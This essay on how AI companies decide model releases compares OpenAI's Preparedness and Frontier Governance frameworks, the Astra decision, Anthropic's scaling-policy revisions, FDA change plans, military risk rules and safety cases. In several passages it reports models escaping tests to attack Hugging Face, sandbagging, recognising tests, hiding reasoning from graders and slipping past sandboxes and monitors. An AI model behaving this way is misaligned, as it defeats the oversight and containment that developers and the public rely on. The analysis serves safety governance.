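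The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded that team at the end of July 2026 and gave its work to senior staff in existing teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI denies disbanding it, and says that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, different people are now responsible for different risks. The Next Web points out that this puts the people who assess a risk beside the engineers who can reduce it, whereas a central team can become a place where warnings are filed and forgotten. But no single team now assesses all the risks together, so the chief executive depends more on the SAG to combine the assessments.

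### Where a written objection goes

Suppose an OpenAI evaluator writes a memo arguing that an update should be held back. If the memo is among the "relevant reports" made to the SAG, OpenAI has promised to keep a record of it, along with the SAG's decision and reasoning. Any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, subject to limits on highly sensitive information. The evaluator could use the summary to check whether the SAG addressed the argument.

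The framework does not require anyone to reply to the memo or send it to the chief executive. It does not say whether the employee can obtain the summary before the release, when it could still affect the decision. A separate Raising Concerns Policy covers possible violations of the framework and problems with how the company implements it. OpenAI promises to investigate reported violations and correct those it can substantiate. But an evaluator who believes the SAG followed the rules and reached the wrong conclusion has no violation to report.

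OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework fills one gap by requiring a written justification for why a model's systemic risks are acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The justification draws on recommendations from the SAG and, where available, outside experts. When OpenAI (2026) introduced the framework in May, it said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. OpenAI refers readers back to Appendix B for how it decides on deployment, so the same person still makes the final decision.

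The stated conditions are useful to someone whose objection was overruled. If the company justified an update by saying that its monitoring catches nearly all misuse, and the monitoring later missed a serious case, the objector could cite the company's own reasoning and ask for a new decision. To do that, the objector must have seen the justification, and OpenAI does not promise to show it to staff. OpenAI also does not say who signs the justification or whether it must address a contrary recommendation from the SAG.

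The Frontier Governance Framework gives the SAG one formal right, to propose changes to the framework, and several executives have the same right. The legal department oversees that process. For customers in the European Union, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees systemic risk, but the document does not explain what that board could do if it disagreed with the chief executive over a release.

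### Two people at Anthropic, councils at Google DeepMind

Companies that publish safety policies tend to promise some internal and external oversight, which METR lists under "accountability" among the policies' common elements. The companies differ in how many people share the release decision.

Anthropic gave the decision to two people. Under the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer received a report on a model's capabilities and decided together whether the model was far enough from a threshold and whether to deploy it. The Responsible Scaling Officer is a member of staff whose job is to reduce catastrophic risk by making sure the company carries out the policy. Before going ahead, the two had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with the report and the feedback they had received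 from inside and outside the company.

A written objection submitted as feedback would therefore have reached people above the two decision-makers, which OpenAI's rules do not guarantee. Staff could also report breaches of the policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and could take complaints about the officer to the board. The 2025 policy did not require the two decision-makers to answer an objection in writing and had no procedure for breaking a tie between them. If both had to agree, the officer in effect had a veto, which supporters of a single leader would want to avoid.

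Anthropic rewrote the policy around its Risk Reports in February 2026, so the 2025 rules show how it originally divided the decision but may not reflect how it does so now. Under the newer version, the board and the Trust must approve a report that relies on marginal risk. This moves such cases further from the single-leader model, because people outside management have to consent.

Google DeepMind relies on committees. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework set alert thresholds to give warning before a model reached a dangerous, or "critical", capability level. When a model reached an alert threshold, the company would draw up a response plan and submit it for approval to a governance body such as its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, or Google's Trust and Compliance Council. A model that had reached a critical capability level could go on general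 release only after the appropriate body had found the safety case adequate.

A member of one of these councils could presumably object. The 2025 framework did not explain how the councils voted, whether they recorded dissent, or which would prevail if two disagreed. A council makes it harder for one enthusiastic executive to push an update through. It also makes it harder to say afterwards who was responsible, which is the main reason for wanting a single leader.

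### The decision on Astra in August 2026

OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how quickly its procedure can work when tests are inconclusive. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 7 August 2026) reports that within days of obtaining new test results, the company considered them alongside expert assessments and concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It applied stricter controls without waiting for proof that Astra had those capabilities. OpenAI had described this practice in its Frontier Governance Framework, which says the company sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it cannot show that the model hasn't.

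As a precaution, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its security work. An executive who also answers for revenue and research schedules can order precautions this disruptive across the whole company, while an adviser can usually only recommend them.

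By 1 September, OpenAI had more evidence and had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, as it announced in *Path to Astra*. The first, uncertain judgement was therefore right, and if OpenAI had waited for a conclusive test, it would have worked on a Critical model under weaker controls for more than three weeks.

The decision also shows how much the leader can settle after a case has already arisen. In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI expected to update it again before any model reached a Critical level. If a model did reach that level, the guideline was to halt further development until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards and security standards. OpenAI had apparently not published an update when Astra came close to that level, and it announced its plan to change the framework only afterwards. During August it defined stricter security requirements and let the Astra work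 that met them continue. Supporters can reasonably say that nobody could have specified those requirements in April 2025. Critics can reply that a leader who writes the standard while a decision on the model is pending is unlikely to write one that the model cannot meet.

Outsiders also do not know whom to hold accountable for the decision, though people inside the company may well know. The Next Web noted in August that OpenAI had not said who made it. The framework allows the chief executive to delegate, and OpenAI has promised to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but not to name the person who decided. Outsiders can therefore only hold the company as a whole responsible, as they could if a committee had decided.

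OpenAI leaves some decisions to teams rather than a single leader. Under its new monitoring rules, an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, and they do not need to consult the chief executive. Such a pause causes little disruption and is easy to end, so there is much less reason to weigh the benefits first than there is with a release.

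### Whose costs the leader bears

Leaders would not feel all the harm from releasing a dangerous model, just as advisers are said not to feel the harm from delay. The company earns revenue from a release, while much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who have no connection with the company. Suppose a leader feels the whole gain from the update in the earlier example but only a tenth of the loss. The leader's break-even point is then 1 ÷ (1 + 5), or about 17%, compared with 2% for someone who counts all the harm. This leader would release the update on the cautious reviewer's estimate of 4.5%, and would have released it on her original estimate of 10%, before anyone ran a test.

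Even an honest and careful leader can overestimate the benefits if they hear from investors and customers every week but never from possible victims. Advisers are supposed to correct for that, but at OpenAI the chief executive they advise also appoints them, for one-year terms. An adviser who hopes for another term has a reason to object less often or more mildly, and the chief executive might take the resulting agreement as evidence that the risk is low.

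OpenAI's commercial position in 2026 gives the concern some weight. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, its annualised revenue had passed $40 billion, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on the core ChatGPT business, according to The Next Web. This does not prove that revenue decided any particular release. The August pauses are evidence against the concern, but they followed a break-in that was already public, so they are weaker evidence of what the leadership would do if the only warning came from its own safety staff.

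California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the pressure did affect decisions. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, he claims that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing models despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain them. He attributes the attack on Hugging Face to a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge, and that the company has since published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

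The suit also illustrates what answering for the result means in practice. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 others whom the complaint does not identify. Bonta wants the company to change its practices and give up profits from those he considers risky. Such a penalty would affect a chief executive through the company's value and perhaps through the board, but that is less direct responsibility than "one accountable leader" suggests.

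Accountability also needs a standard by which others can judge the decision. The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but gives no probability or level of confidence that would count as sufficient. AI Lab Watch considers version 2 clearly better than its predecessor, but objects in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards contain almost nothing about the level of assurance, so the framework is not much of a commitment. The leader can therefore defend a release that goes badly by maintaining that the safeguards looked sufficient at the time, and nobody learns from a successful release whether the risk was acceptable or the company was lucky.

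### Records, summaries and the board

Defenders of OpenAI's arrangement can reasonably reply that other people can scrutinise the leader's decision. OpenAI records the SAG's reasoning, lets staff request summaries, and publishes its own reasoning for major deployments, though it may redact details to protect safety or intellectual property. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information and review decisions, and the board can reverse them. A chief executive who overrules the SAG therefore knows that others may read the record of its advice.

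The record is the strongest part of this reply, because it helps even if nobody reverses the decision. Without one, anyone involved in a bad release can later say they had doubts. A dated recommendation with reasons shows who warned of what, and over many releases it would show whether the SAG's warnings tend to be right. The leader should give them more weight if they do, but if most were false alarms, the complaint about overcautious advisers would have some support. OpenAI has not published a comparison of the SAG's warnings with what happened after release.

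The summaries are a weaker check. They describe the SAG's recommendation, so an employee may learn that the SAG advised against a release without learning why the chief executive went ahead. An employee also has to know that there is something to ask about. Objectors would have a stronger check, though not a veto, if the chair had to pass on dissenting opinions in full and the leader had to answer them in writing before the release. This rule would be compatible with the single-leader view and would require little except the leader's time.

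The board has the most power in the procedure. It can reverse a decision "where necessary", but OpenAI does not require it to review each one. The board can act on a disagreement only if it knows there is one, and under Appendix B much of its information comes from the leadership whose decision it would be reviewing. Neither the SAG nor an individual objector has a stated right to take a rejected recommendation directly to the board.

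## The case for rules fixed before the test

If leaders decide after seeing the test results, they and their advisers can choose which results to take most seriously. People who prefer fixed rules want the organisation to write down, before the test, which results would permit a release and which would stop it. The experts still have to argue about the pass mark, but they do so before anyone knows which side it will favour. Once the results arrive, they should only have to check whether the update reached the mark.

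When people can choose how to read a test after seeing its results, the test becomes less reliable, even if everyone is honest. The test in the earlier example missed 40% of flawed updates. Suppose there are five reasonable ways to read its results, and each independently misses 40% of flawed updates. People who want the release will then find at least one reading that clears a flawed update about 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵). Similarly, if each reading independently has a 5% false-alarm rate, opponents will find at least one that counts against a sound update about 23% of the time. Real readings of the same data overlap, so the true figures would be lower.

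The cautious reviewer and her confident colleague would have agreed on what to recommend after an independent follow-up test, whatever its result. They could therefore have signed a statement beforehand that they would recommend releasing the update if the test came back clean and holding it if the test raised a flag.

### Plans for updating medical devices

In the United States, a company that sells a medical device normally needs fresh authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is slow for software that its makers want to retrain regularly. In December 2022, Congress therefore allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application, provided that it follows the plan. The FDA issued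 its guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make, such as retraining the software on images from a new type of scanner.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release it. It includes acceptance criteria, the results that an updated version has to achieve.
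- The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of each change, including how several changes might interact, and how the protocol keeps the risks under control.

If an update misses one of its criteria, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the update. The manufacturer can correct the fault and test again under the same protocol, but it generally needs new authorisation to loosen the criterion. The ordinary rules apply to any change the plan does not describe.

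In an invented example, a program flags brain scans that may show a stroke. It finds 90% of strokes and leaves 85% of other scans unflagged. Under the plan, each retrained version must find at least 90% of strokes and leave at least 83% of other scans unflagged. The manufacturer tests a new version on 1,000 scans with a stroke and 1,000 without. The new version finds 930 of the strokes, which is enough, but leaves only 810 of the other scans unflagged, 20 too few.

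The engineers may still want to release it. In a hospital with 10,000 such scans a year, 500 of them showing a stroke, the new version would find 15 more strokes and raise 380 more false alarms. A stroke specialist might think this a good trade-off, while a radiologist who has to check every alarm might not. Under the plan, the old version stays in use for now, because the manufacturer chose the acceptable trade-off when it wrote the criteria. The manufacturer can use the specialist's argument to support an application to change the second criterion. If the specialist is right, patients are worse off until the FDA agrees to the change.

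With 1,000 scans, the result also has a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points either way, so the new version's true rate could be slightly above 83%. A careful plan specifies whether the score or the bottom of its margin of error has to reach the mark. The second rule is stricter and would require a score of about 85%, roughly what the existing version achieves.

Retries need a rule as well. If a version that ought to fail has a 10% chance of passing by luck, and the manufacturer tests five such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 41%. Fresh test data stops developers from gradually fitting the software to the test, but it does not remove this problem.

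### Military rules on who accepts a risk

Armed forces cannot always rely on a pass mark, because a commander may need a system despite its dangers. MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's system safety standard, instead sets in advance how senior an official must be to accept a given risk. The department published it in 2012 and amended it in September 2023.

Engineers first rate how severe the result of a hazard could be. "Catastrophic", for example, covers a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. They then rate how probable the result is, and look up the risk level:

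| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Under the department's acquisition rules, a programme manager can accept a low or medium risk. A serious risk goes to a programme executive officer, who oversees several programmes, and a high risk goes to the service's top acquisition official. (In November 2025 the department announced that "portfolio acquisition executives" would replace programme executive officers.) A representative of the system's future users must formally agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk.

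Suppose two engineers agree that a hazard could kill someone, but one rates its likelihood as occasional and the other as remote. The first rating makes the risk high and the second makes it serious, so the choice of rating determines who will decide. Managers in a hurry have a reason to prefer the lower rating. A rule that the higher rating counts until the engineers agree would remove that reason.

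Probability ratings work badly for software, because a new program has no record of failures to base them on. Engineers instead consider how much control the software has over the hazard. If it could cause a catastrophe before anyone had time to intervene, they must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. If they don't finish this work, they must record the software's contribution to the risk as high. This rule fixes in advance how engineers treat missing evidence. The method suits ordinary programs better than large AI models, whose behaviour depends mostly on weights that nobody can read like code.

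Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, adds rules for weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Under the January 2023 version, a software change triggers regression testing, which repeats earlier tests to check that critical safety features still work. If the change gives the weapon new ways of operating, testers must examine those too. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development and again before fielding. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved.

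An unchanged program can therefore need a new review because the armed forces want to use it somewhere else. But the directive does not define "substantially", so officials can still disagree about whether a change qualifies. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review, though not the legal review, if there is an urgent military need.

The UK Ministry of Defence leaves more to the people responsible for each system. Its November 2024 rules, JSP 936 (*Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*), require senior officers to take responsibility for AI in their part of the organisation, and project teams to manage safety, legal and ethical risks throughout a system's life. Each project needs criteria that suit its system and use, rather than a common pass mark. This makes it easier for a team to choose a relevant test, but also a lenient one.

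### OpenAI's indicative thresholds

OpenAI also sets scores in advance, which its Preparedness Framework calls "indicative thresholds", but they have less force than the criteria in an FDA plan. OpenAI uses "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how sound the test was, to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) could therefore conclude that a model with a high score is below the capability threshold.

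Organisations can have good reasons to discount a test result after seeing it. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.61 on a test with a cut-off of 0.6, and few people would want such a small difference to decide anything by itself. A test with a serious fault should count for less, whichever way it comes out. But people look harder for faults in a test when they dislike the result. Anthropic's one-sided follow-up to its staff survey had this weakness. OpenAI could reduce the problem by having evaluators list a test's known faults before they see the score.

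The framework has firmer rules on safeguards. For each one, OpenAI commits to choosing how to measure its effectiveness and what level it must reach. The framework also suggests a response to sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it would under real conditions. Evaluators would have to either bring out the model's full ability or assume a cautious upper bound on it. This helps when experts disagree about a suspiciously low score, because they can take precautions before settling why the model did badly.

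A numerical threshold can still be slow to confirm. One of OpenAI's signs of "Critical" ability in AI self-improvement is a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. By the time anyone could confirm this, the company would already have had months of very fast progress. OpenAI therefore also has an earlier sign, an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, but experts can more easily disagree about whether a model has reached that point.

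OpenAI's requirements can also change with its competitors' behaviour, because the clause on rival releases lets it lower its safeguards after a competitor releases a less protected model. The reasoning is that the rival has already raised the risk to the world, so OpenAI's safeguards can prevent less of it. To avoid a race to the bottom, OpenAI promises to share information showing that its safeguards are still stronger than the rival's.

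It is better to write such an exception in advance than to invent one after a rival's release. But OpenAI may use it only if the overall risk does not "meaningfully" increase, and OpenAI gives no figure for a meaningful increase. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival's model creates a 1% chance of disaster each year, and OpenAI's model adds 0.1 percentage points with full safeguards or 0.3 with weaker ones. The weaker safeguards would raise the total from 1.1% to 1.3%, which some would call a small increase, though OpenAI's own contribution would have tripled. If four companies did the same, the total would rise from 1.4% to 2.2%, even though each had kept stronger safeguards than the rival.

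### The end of Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic once had a stricter rule, set out in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. That version made "if-then" commitments, which required the company to have certain safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of ability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. The second version, in October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

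Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy now separates the safeguards that Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its competitors do from more ambitious ones that it recommends for the whole industry. The company says it cannot commit to following the more ambitious ones on its own.

Anthropic gave three reasons. Its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, which left the size of the risk unclear. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous too. Stronger models also tend to be available by the time such a trial ends. Anthropic had applied the stricter safeguards in these doubtful cases, but it found that uncertain evidence did little to persuade other companies and governments to act.

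The other reasons were political and practical. The US government had shifted its focus towards competitiveness and growth, and safety had made little progress at the federal level. Some of the safeguards for future models might also be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, found that protection against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. The company could have defined these safeguards to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

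Much of this was a response to competition. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened. In a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost reported, it also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

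The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two cases. Both concern "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

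Neither commitment covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, because Anthropic would not have a clear lead and not all of its competitors would have strong safeguards. A pause might be hardest for the company in such a race, but safety staff would also have the most reason to want a firm rule to support their case.

Critics objected that people had relied on the old pledge. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, had contrasted it with vaguer promises, and had invited the commenter to hold Anthropic to it. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some of them now doubt the safety commitments of every AI company.

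Whether the change was reasonable depends on what the pledge was for. If it was meant to encourage other companies to adopt similar rules, Anthropic can argue that this had partly worked and that pausing alone would achieve little more. But the pledge needed to hold under competition if its purpose was to make the company stop when stopping was expensive. Anthropic deserves some credit for withdrawing the pledge openly, before it reached the higher levels, rather than leaving in print a promise it no longer intended to keep.

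Anthropic did later slow down, though no pledge required it to. In November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and delayed training its next one. It also set a 14-day wait before it uses newly trained AI for research on future models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argues for slowing down enough to develop it safely. These steps show that a company can hold back voluntarily, but safety staff cannot tell from them what would happen the next time they asked for a delay and the leadership disagreed.

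### When the rules do not fit

Rules can only cover failures that people anticipated, and tests can only cover those that evaluators know how to measure. OpenAI acknowledges the second limit explicitly, applying its main thresholds to a type of risk only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that the company can measure the relevant ability. In April 2025, sandbagging and the ability to carry out long tasks without human direction did not qualify, so OpenAI listed them as subjects for further research.

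OpenAI had nevertheless foreseen part of what went wrong in July 2026. Its framework warned that a model with strong hacking skills and the ability to work alone for long periods might get past sandboxing and monitoring. But for models at the "High" level of hacking ability, it required safeguards against misalignment only for large-scale internal deployment. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test, which that requirement did not cover.

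In October 2024 Anthropic replaced prespecified evaluations with a requirement to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. The company explained that fixed tests might miss new risks or be too strict, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. This is a serious objection to fixing the tests in advance, but a weaker one to fixing the rules for acting on their results. A company can replace an outdated test and still decide, before running the new one, which score will require a delay.

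An FDA plan has a limited scope, so unexpected changes fall outside it. If the manufacturer of the stroke program wanted the program to find tumours too, it could not use the criteria for strokes and would have to return to the ordinary process. AI companies could similarly suspend the usual pass marks and hold a full review by default whenever an update showed an unexpected kind of behaviour. Their own staff would still conduct that review, rather than a regulator.

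### Who can rewrite the rules

The manufacturer of a medical device cannot loosen its own plan after a bad result, but AI companies can usually amend their policies. METR compared twelve of these policies in December 2025. Nine had conditions for halting deployment, eight had conditions for halting development, and all twelve had provisions for updating the policy. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model meets the policy and can also propose changes to it, but the board must approve those changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

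Several of Anthropic's changes relaxed requirements that it had found hard to meet. In October 2024, the company reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It also found that some tests had not used basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, and that tests in one area had not been designed to provide the safety margin the policy described. It judged that these lapses had created minimal risk at most. It extended the interval between evaluations to six months to avoid rushed work, and dropped the fixed margin because evaluators could not yet make such precise predictions.

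In May 2025, Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards into use for the first time. That month it also changed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model. Anthropic argued that the threats in question did not depend much on this kind of theft. That may be right, but a company that narrows a requirement just as it takes effect gives people reason to suspect that it could not meet the original.

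Anthropic has changed the threshold for automated AI research twice since version 3.0. In April 2026, it specified that the threshold meant a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not a doubling of researchers' productivity. In July, it added that a model would not cross the threshold if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. The company reasoned that a steady trend might well continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway acceleration. So METR's November estimate of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research could not show whether Mythos 5.2 had crossed the threshold, even if everyone accepted the figure.

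Defenders of fixed rules reply that outsiders can at least see when a company changes a public rule. They can compare the versions, ask for reasons and judge whether the company changed the rule because it learned something or wanted a different answer. Anthropic commits to publishing each new version of its policy by the date it takes effect, with a record of the changes. After version 3.0 came out, readers pointed out two unclear passages, and Anthropic revised both within six weeks. One revision clarified that the company could still pause when the policy did not require it.

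Anthropic's public log is less helpful for some changes than for others. It links to marked-up comparisons for several minor versions, but not for version 3.0, the complete rewrite. Readers also cannot see a change in how strictly the company interprets the same words. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met the goal in October, almost three months early. The goal and its deadline were public from the start, but Anthropic itself judged whether its internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate", which was the measure of success.

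Legislation can make the published rules harder to ignore. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If they make a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and justify it. But companies can choose which promises go into the document that the law covers. Anthropic has a separate framework for complying with the law and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. OpenAI put only the relevant parts of its approach into its Frontier Governance Framework and says some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires.

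Publication also does little for an evaluator whose objection depends on a rule that the company changes while the model is under review. A company could prevent this by applying any looser rule only to models whose tests have not yet begun. It could still tighten a rule at once if a test revealed a new danger. To release an update that failed the old rule, it would have to openly record an exception and the name of the person who granted it.

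## The case for holding an update until its safety is shown

Rules written before a test can still allow an update to be released when the result is unclear. People who take a more cautious view would hold the update in that case, because they think whoever wants to release it must show that it is safe enough, and objectors do not have to show that it is dangerous.

If the confident colleague has the burden of proof, his own estimate is not enough to justify release. After one clean test he put the chance of a flaw at 0.4%, below the break-even point of about 2%, but he now needs evidence that would also convince the cautious reviewer, who started at 10%. With the same 5% rate of false alarms, a single clean test could do that only if the test caught at least 83% of flawed models, and theirs caught 60%. To convince someone who started at 50%, it would have to catch about 98%. An organisation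 with this rule therefore has to decide whose doubts the evidence must overcome, or one determined pessimist could hold up every update.

### How a safety case works

Whoever has the burden of proof can try to meet it with a safety case, an argument that a system is safe enough. Engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power write safety cases, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reconsiders how AI developers should write them. By the paper's definition, the argument applies only "in a given context". For example, a model may be safe enough for 200 employees on an isolated network but too dangerous for the public.

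The people making the safety case start with a top claim about what is safe, for whom and under what conditions. They support it with sub-claims, and support each sub-claim with evidence such as test results. They also have to explain why the sub-claims together are enough to make the top claim true. A reviewer then attacks the argument by looking for evidence that is weaker than it appears, hazards that were left out, and ways the top claim could be false even if every sub-claim is true.

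Suppose a company has trained a coding model to be more persistent and wants its employees to try it on 10,000 tasks. The top claim is that the chance of the model breaking into an outside system during the trial is no more than 5%. With invented numbers, the case might look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely tries to get around a security barrier | No attempts in 1,000 test tasks | At most 3 attempts per 1,000 tasks |
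| The sandbox stops nearly every attempt | It stopped all 300 staged attempts | At most 1 attempt in 100 gets through |
| Monitors catch most attempts that get through | They caught 90% of staged break-outs in time | 1 break-out in 10 succeeds |

In 10,000 tasks the model would make at most 30 break-in attempts. On average, at most 0.3 of these would get past the sandbox, and at most 0.03 would also escape the monitors. The chance of a break-in is therefore no more than 3%, which is within the limit.

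The reviewer reads the transcripts and finds that in 600 of the 1,000 test tasks, the model remarked that the barrier looked like part of a test. Those 600 tasks are now poor evidence that the model will behave well at work, though they don't show that it would misbehave. With only the other 400, the upper bound rises from 3 attempts per 1,000 tasks to 7.5, and the chance of a break-in rises to 7.5%. The authors no longer have a case for the trial they proposed, even though nobody has seen the model do anything wrong. They could write more realistic tests or strengthen the sandbox. They could also shorten the trial to 5,000 tasks, which would lower the chance of a break-in to about 3.8%, provided that the model did not also recognise the remaining tests without mentioning it.

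The reviewer could also accept all the evidence but dispute the multiplication. The monitors caught 90% of staged break-outs, but a model skilled enough to defeat the sandbox may also be good at hiding from monitors. If they caught only half of the real break-outs, the original 3% would become 15%. Repeating the first test would not help, because the fault is in the multiplication.

Apollo Research, one of the outside evaluators now working at OpenAI, is examining a real set of sub-claims of this kind about subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo will assess the claims that training gave models no incentive for subversion, that strong tests fail to draw it out, that models have never attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The last claim supports the two before it, because if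 a model could subvert its developer without leaving detectable reasoning, the fact that nobody had noticed an attempt would be much weaker evidence that none had occurred.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

In its September 2026 guidelines, OpenAI proposed that developers bear the burden of proving safety before they continue a frontier reinforcement learning run. Their safety documents would cover how they train the model to behave, contain it and monitor it.

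Some of the proposals address ways that tests can become inconclusive. According to The Indian Express, developers should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds for blocking a run. A developer could then have to stop because its tests had become uninformative, even if the model had passed them all. OpenAI also recommends that automated graders, the programs that score a model's work during training, should not have access to its step-by-step reasoning. If graders penalised suspicious reasoning, the model might learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while continuing the same behaviour. OpenAI also suggests storing transcripts of the model's activity where nobody can alter them, so that investigators have records they can trust.

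OpenAI wants several senior managers to review the safety case for each training run, each with the power to veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* names the research lead or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist as reviewers. The managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a top-priority safety alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

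The head of safety would therefore have more power over a training run than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) has over a release, because the SAG only makes recommendations. This makes some sense, since a company knows least about a model while still training it. But here too, adding vetoes means blocking more sound runs by mistake. If three managers each independently objected to 10% of sound runs, together they would block 27% of them. They might also all fail to object to a bad run, because they work for the same company and feel the same pressure to keep up with competitors.

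Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that one level of management does not hold them all. He welcomes the guidelines, which also provide for dissents in the form of "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that a project has failed and explain how it happened. He worries most that a safety case built by listing risks protects only against the risks listed. He also wants a company to record an incident whenever a model attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard prevents it. In the coding example, these records would show how often the model tries to get around a barrier in real work, which the reviewer needed to know.

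OpenAI said in September that it was still working on a framework to codify these practices. Until OpenAI decides how strong a safety case must be, two managers could agree on every fact in one and still disagree about whether it is good enough.

### A review before each stage

OpenAI says that by 18 November it had introduced safety cases and was requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Before each new stage, safety reviewers must judge whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access.

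For models in research, much of the evidence is about containment, including the escape tests that OpenAI runs with its strongest models. OpenAI also tests how reliably monitors can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that doesn't. If monitors detect bad behaviour, staff can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

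Some of this evidence loses its value when the model moves on. Employees can connect a model in internal use to the wider internet, Slack, the company's code and its internal systems, so proof that a sandbox held is no longer much help, and the model's own behaviour is harder to test. For Astra, OpenAI added a mandatory alignment evaluation before wider internal use, as Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, reports. (Lehane is the company's chief global affairs officer.)

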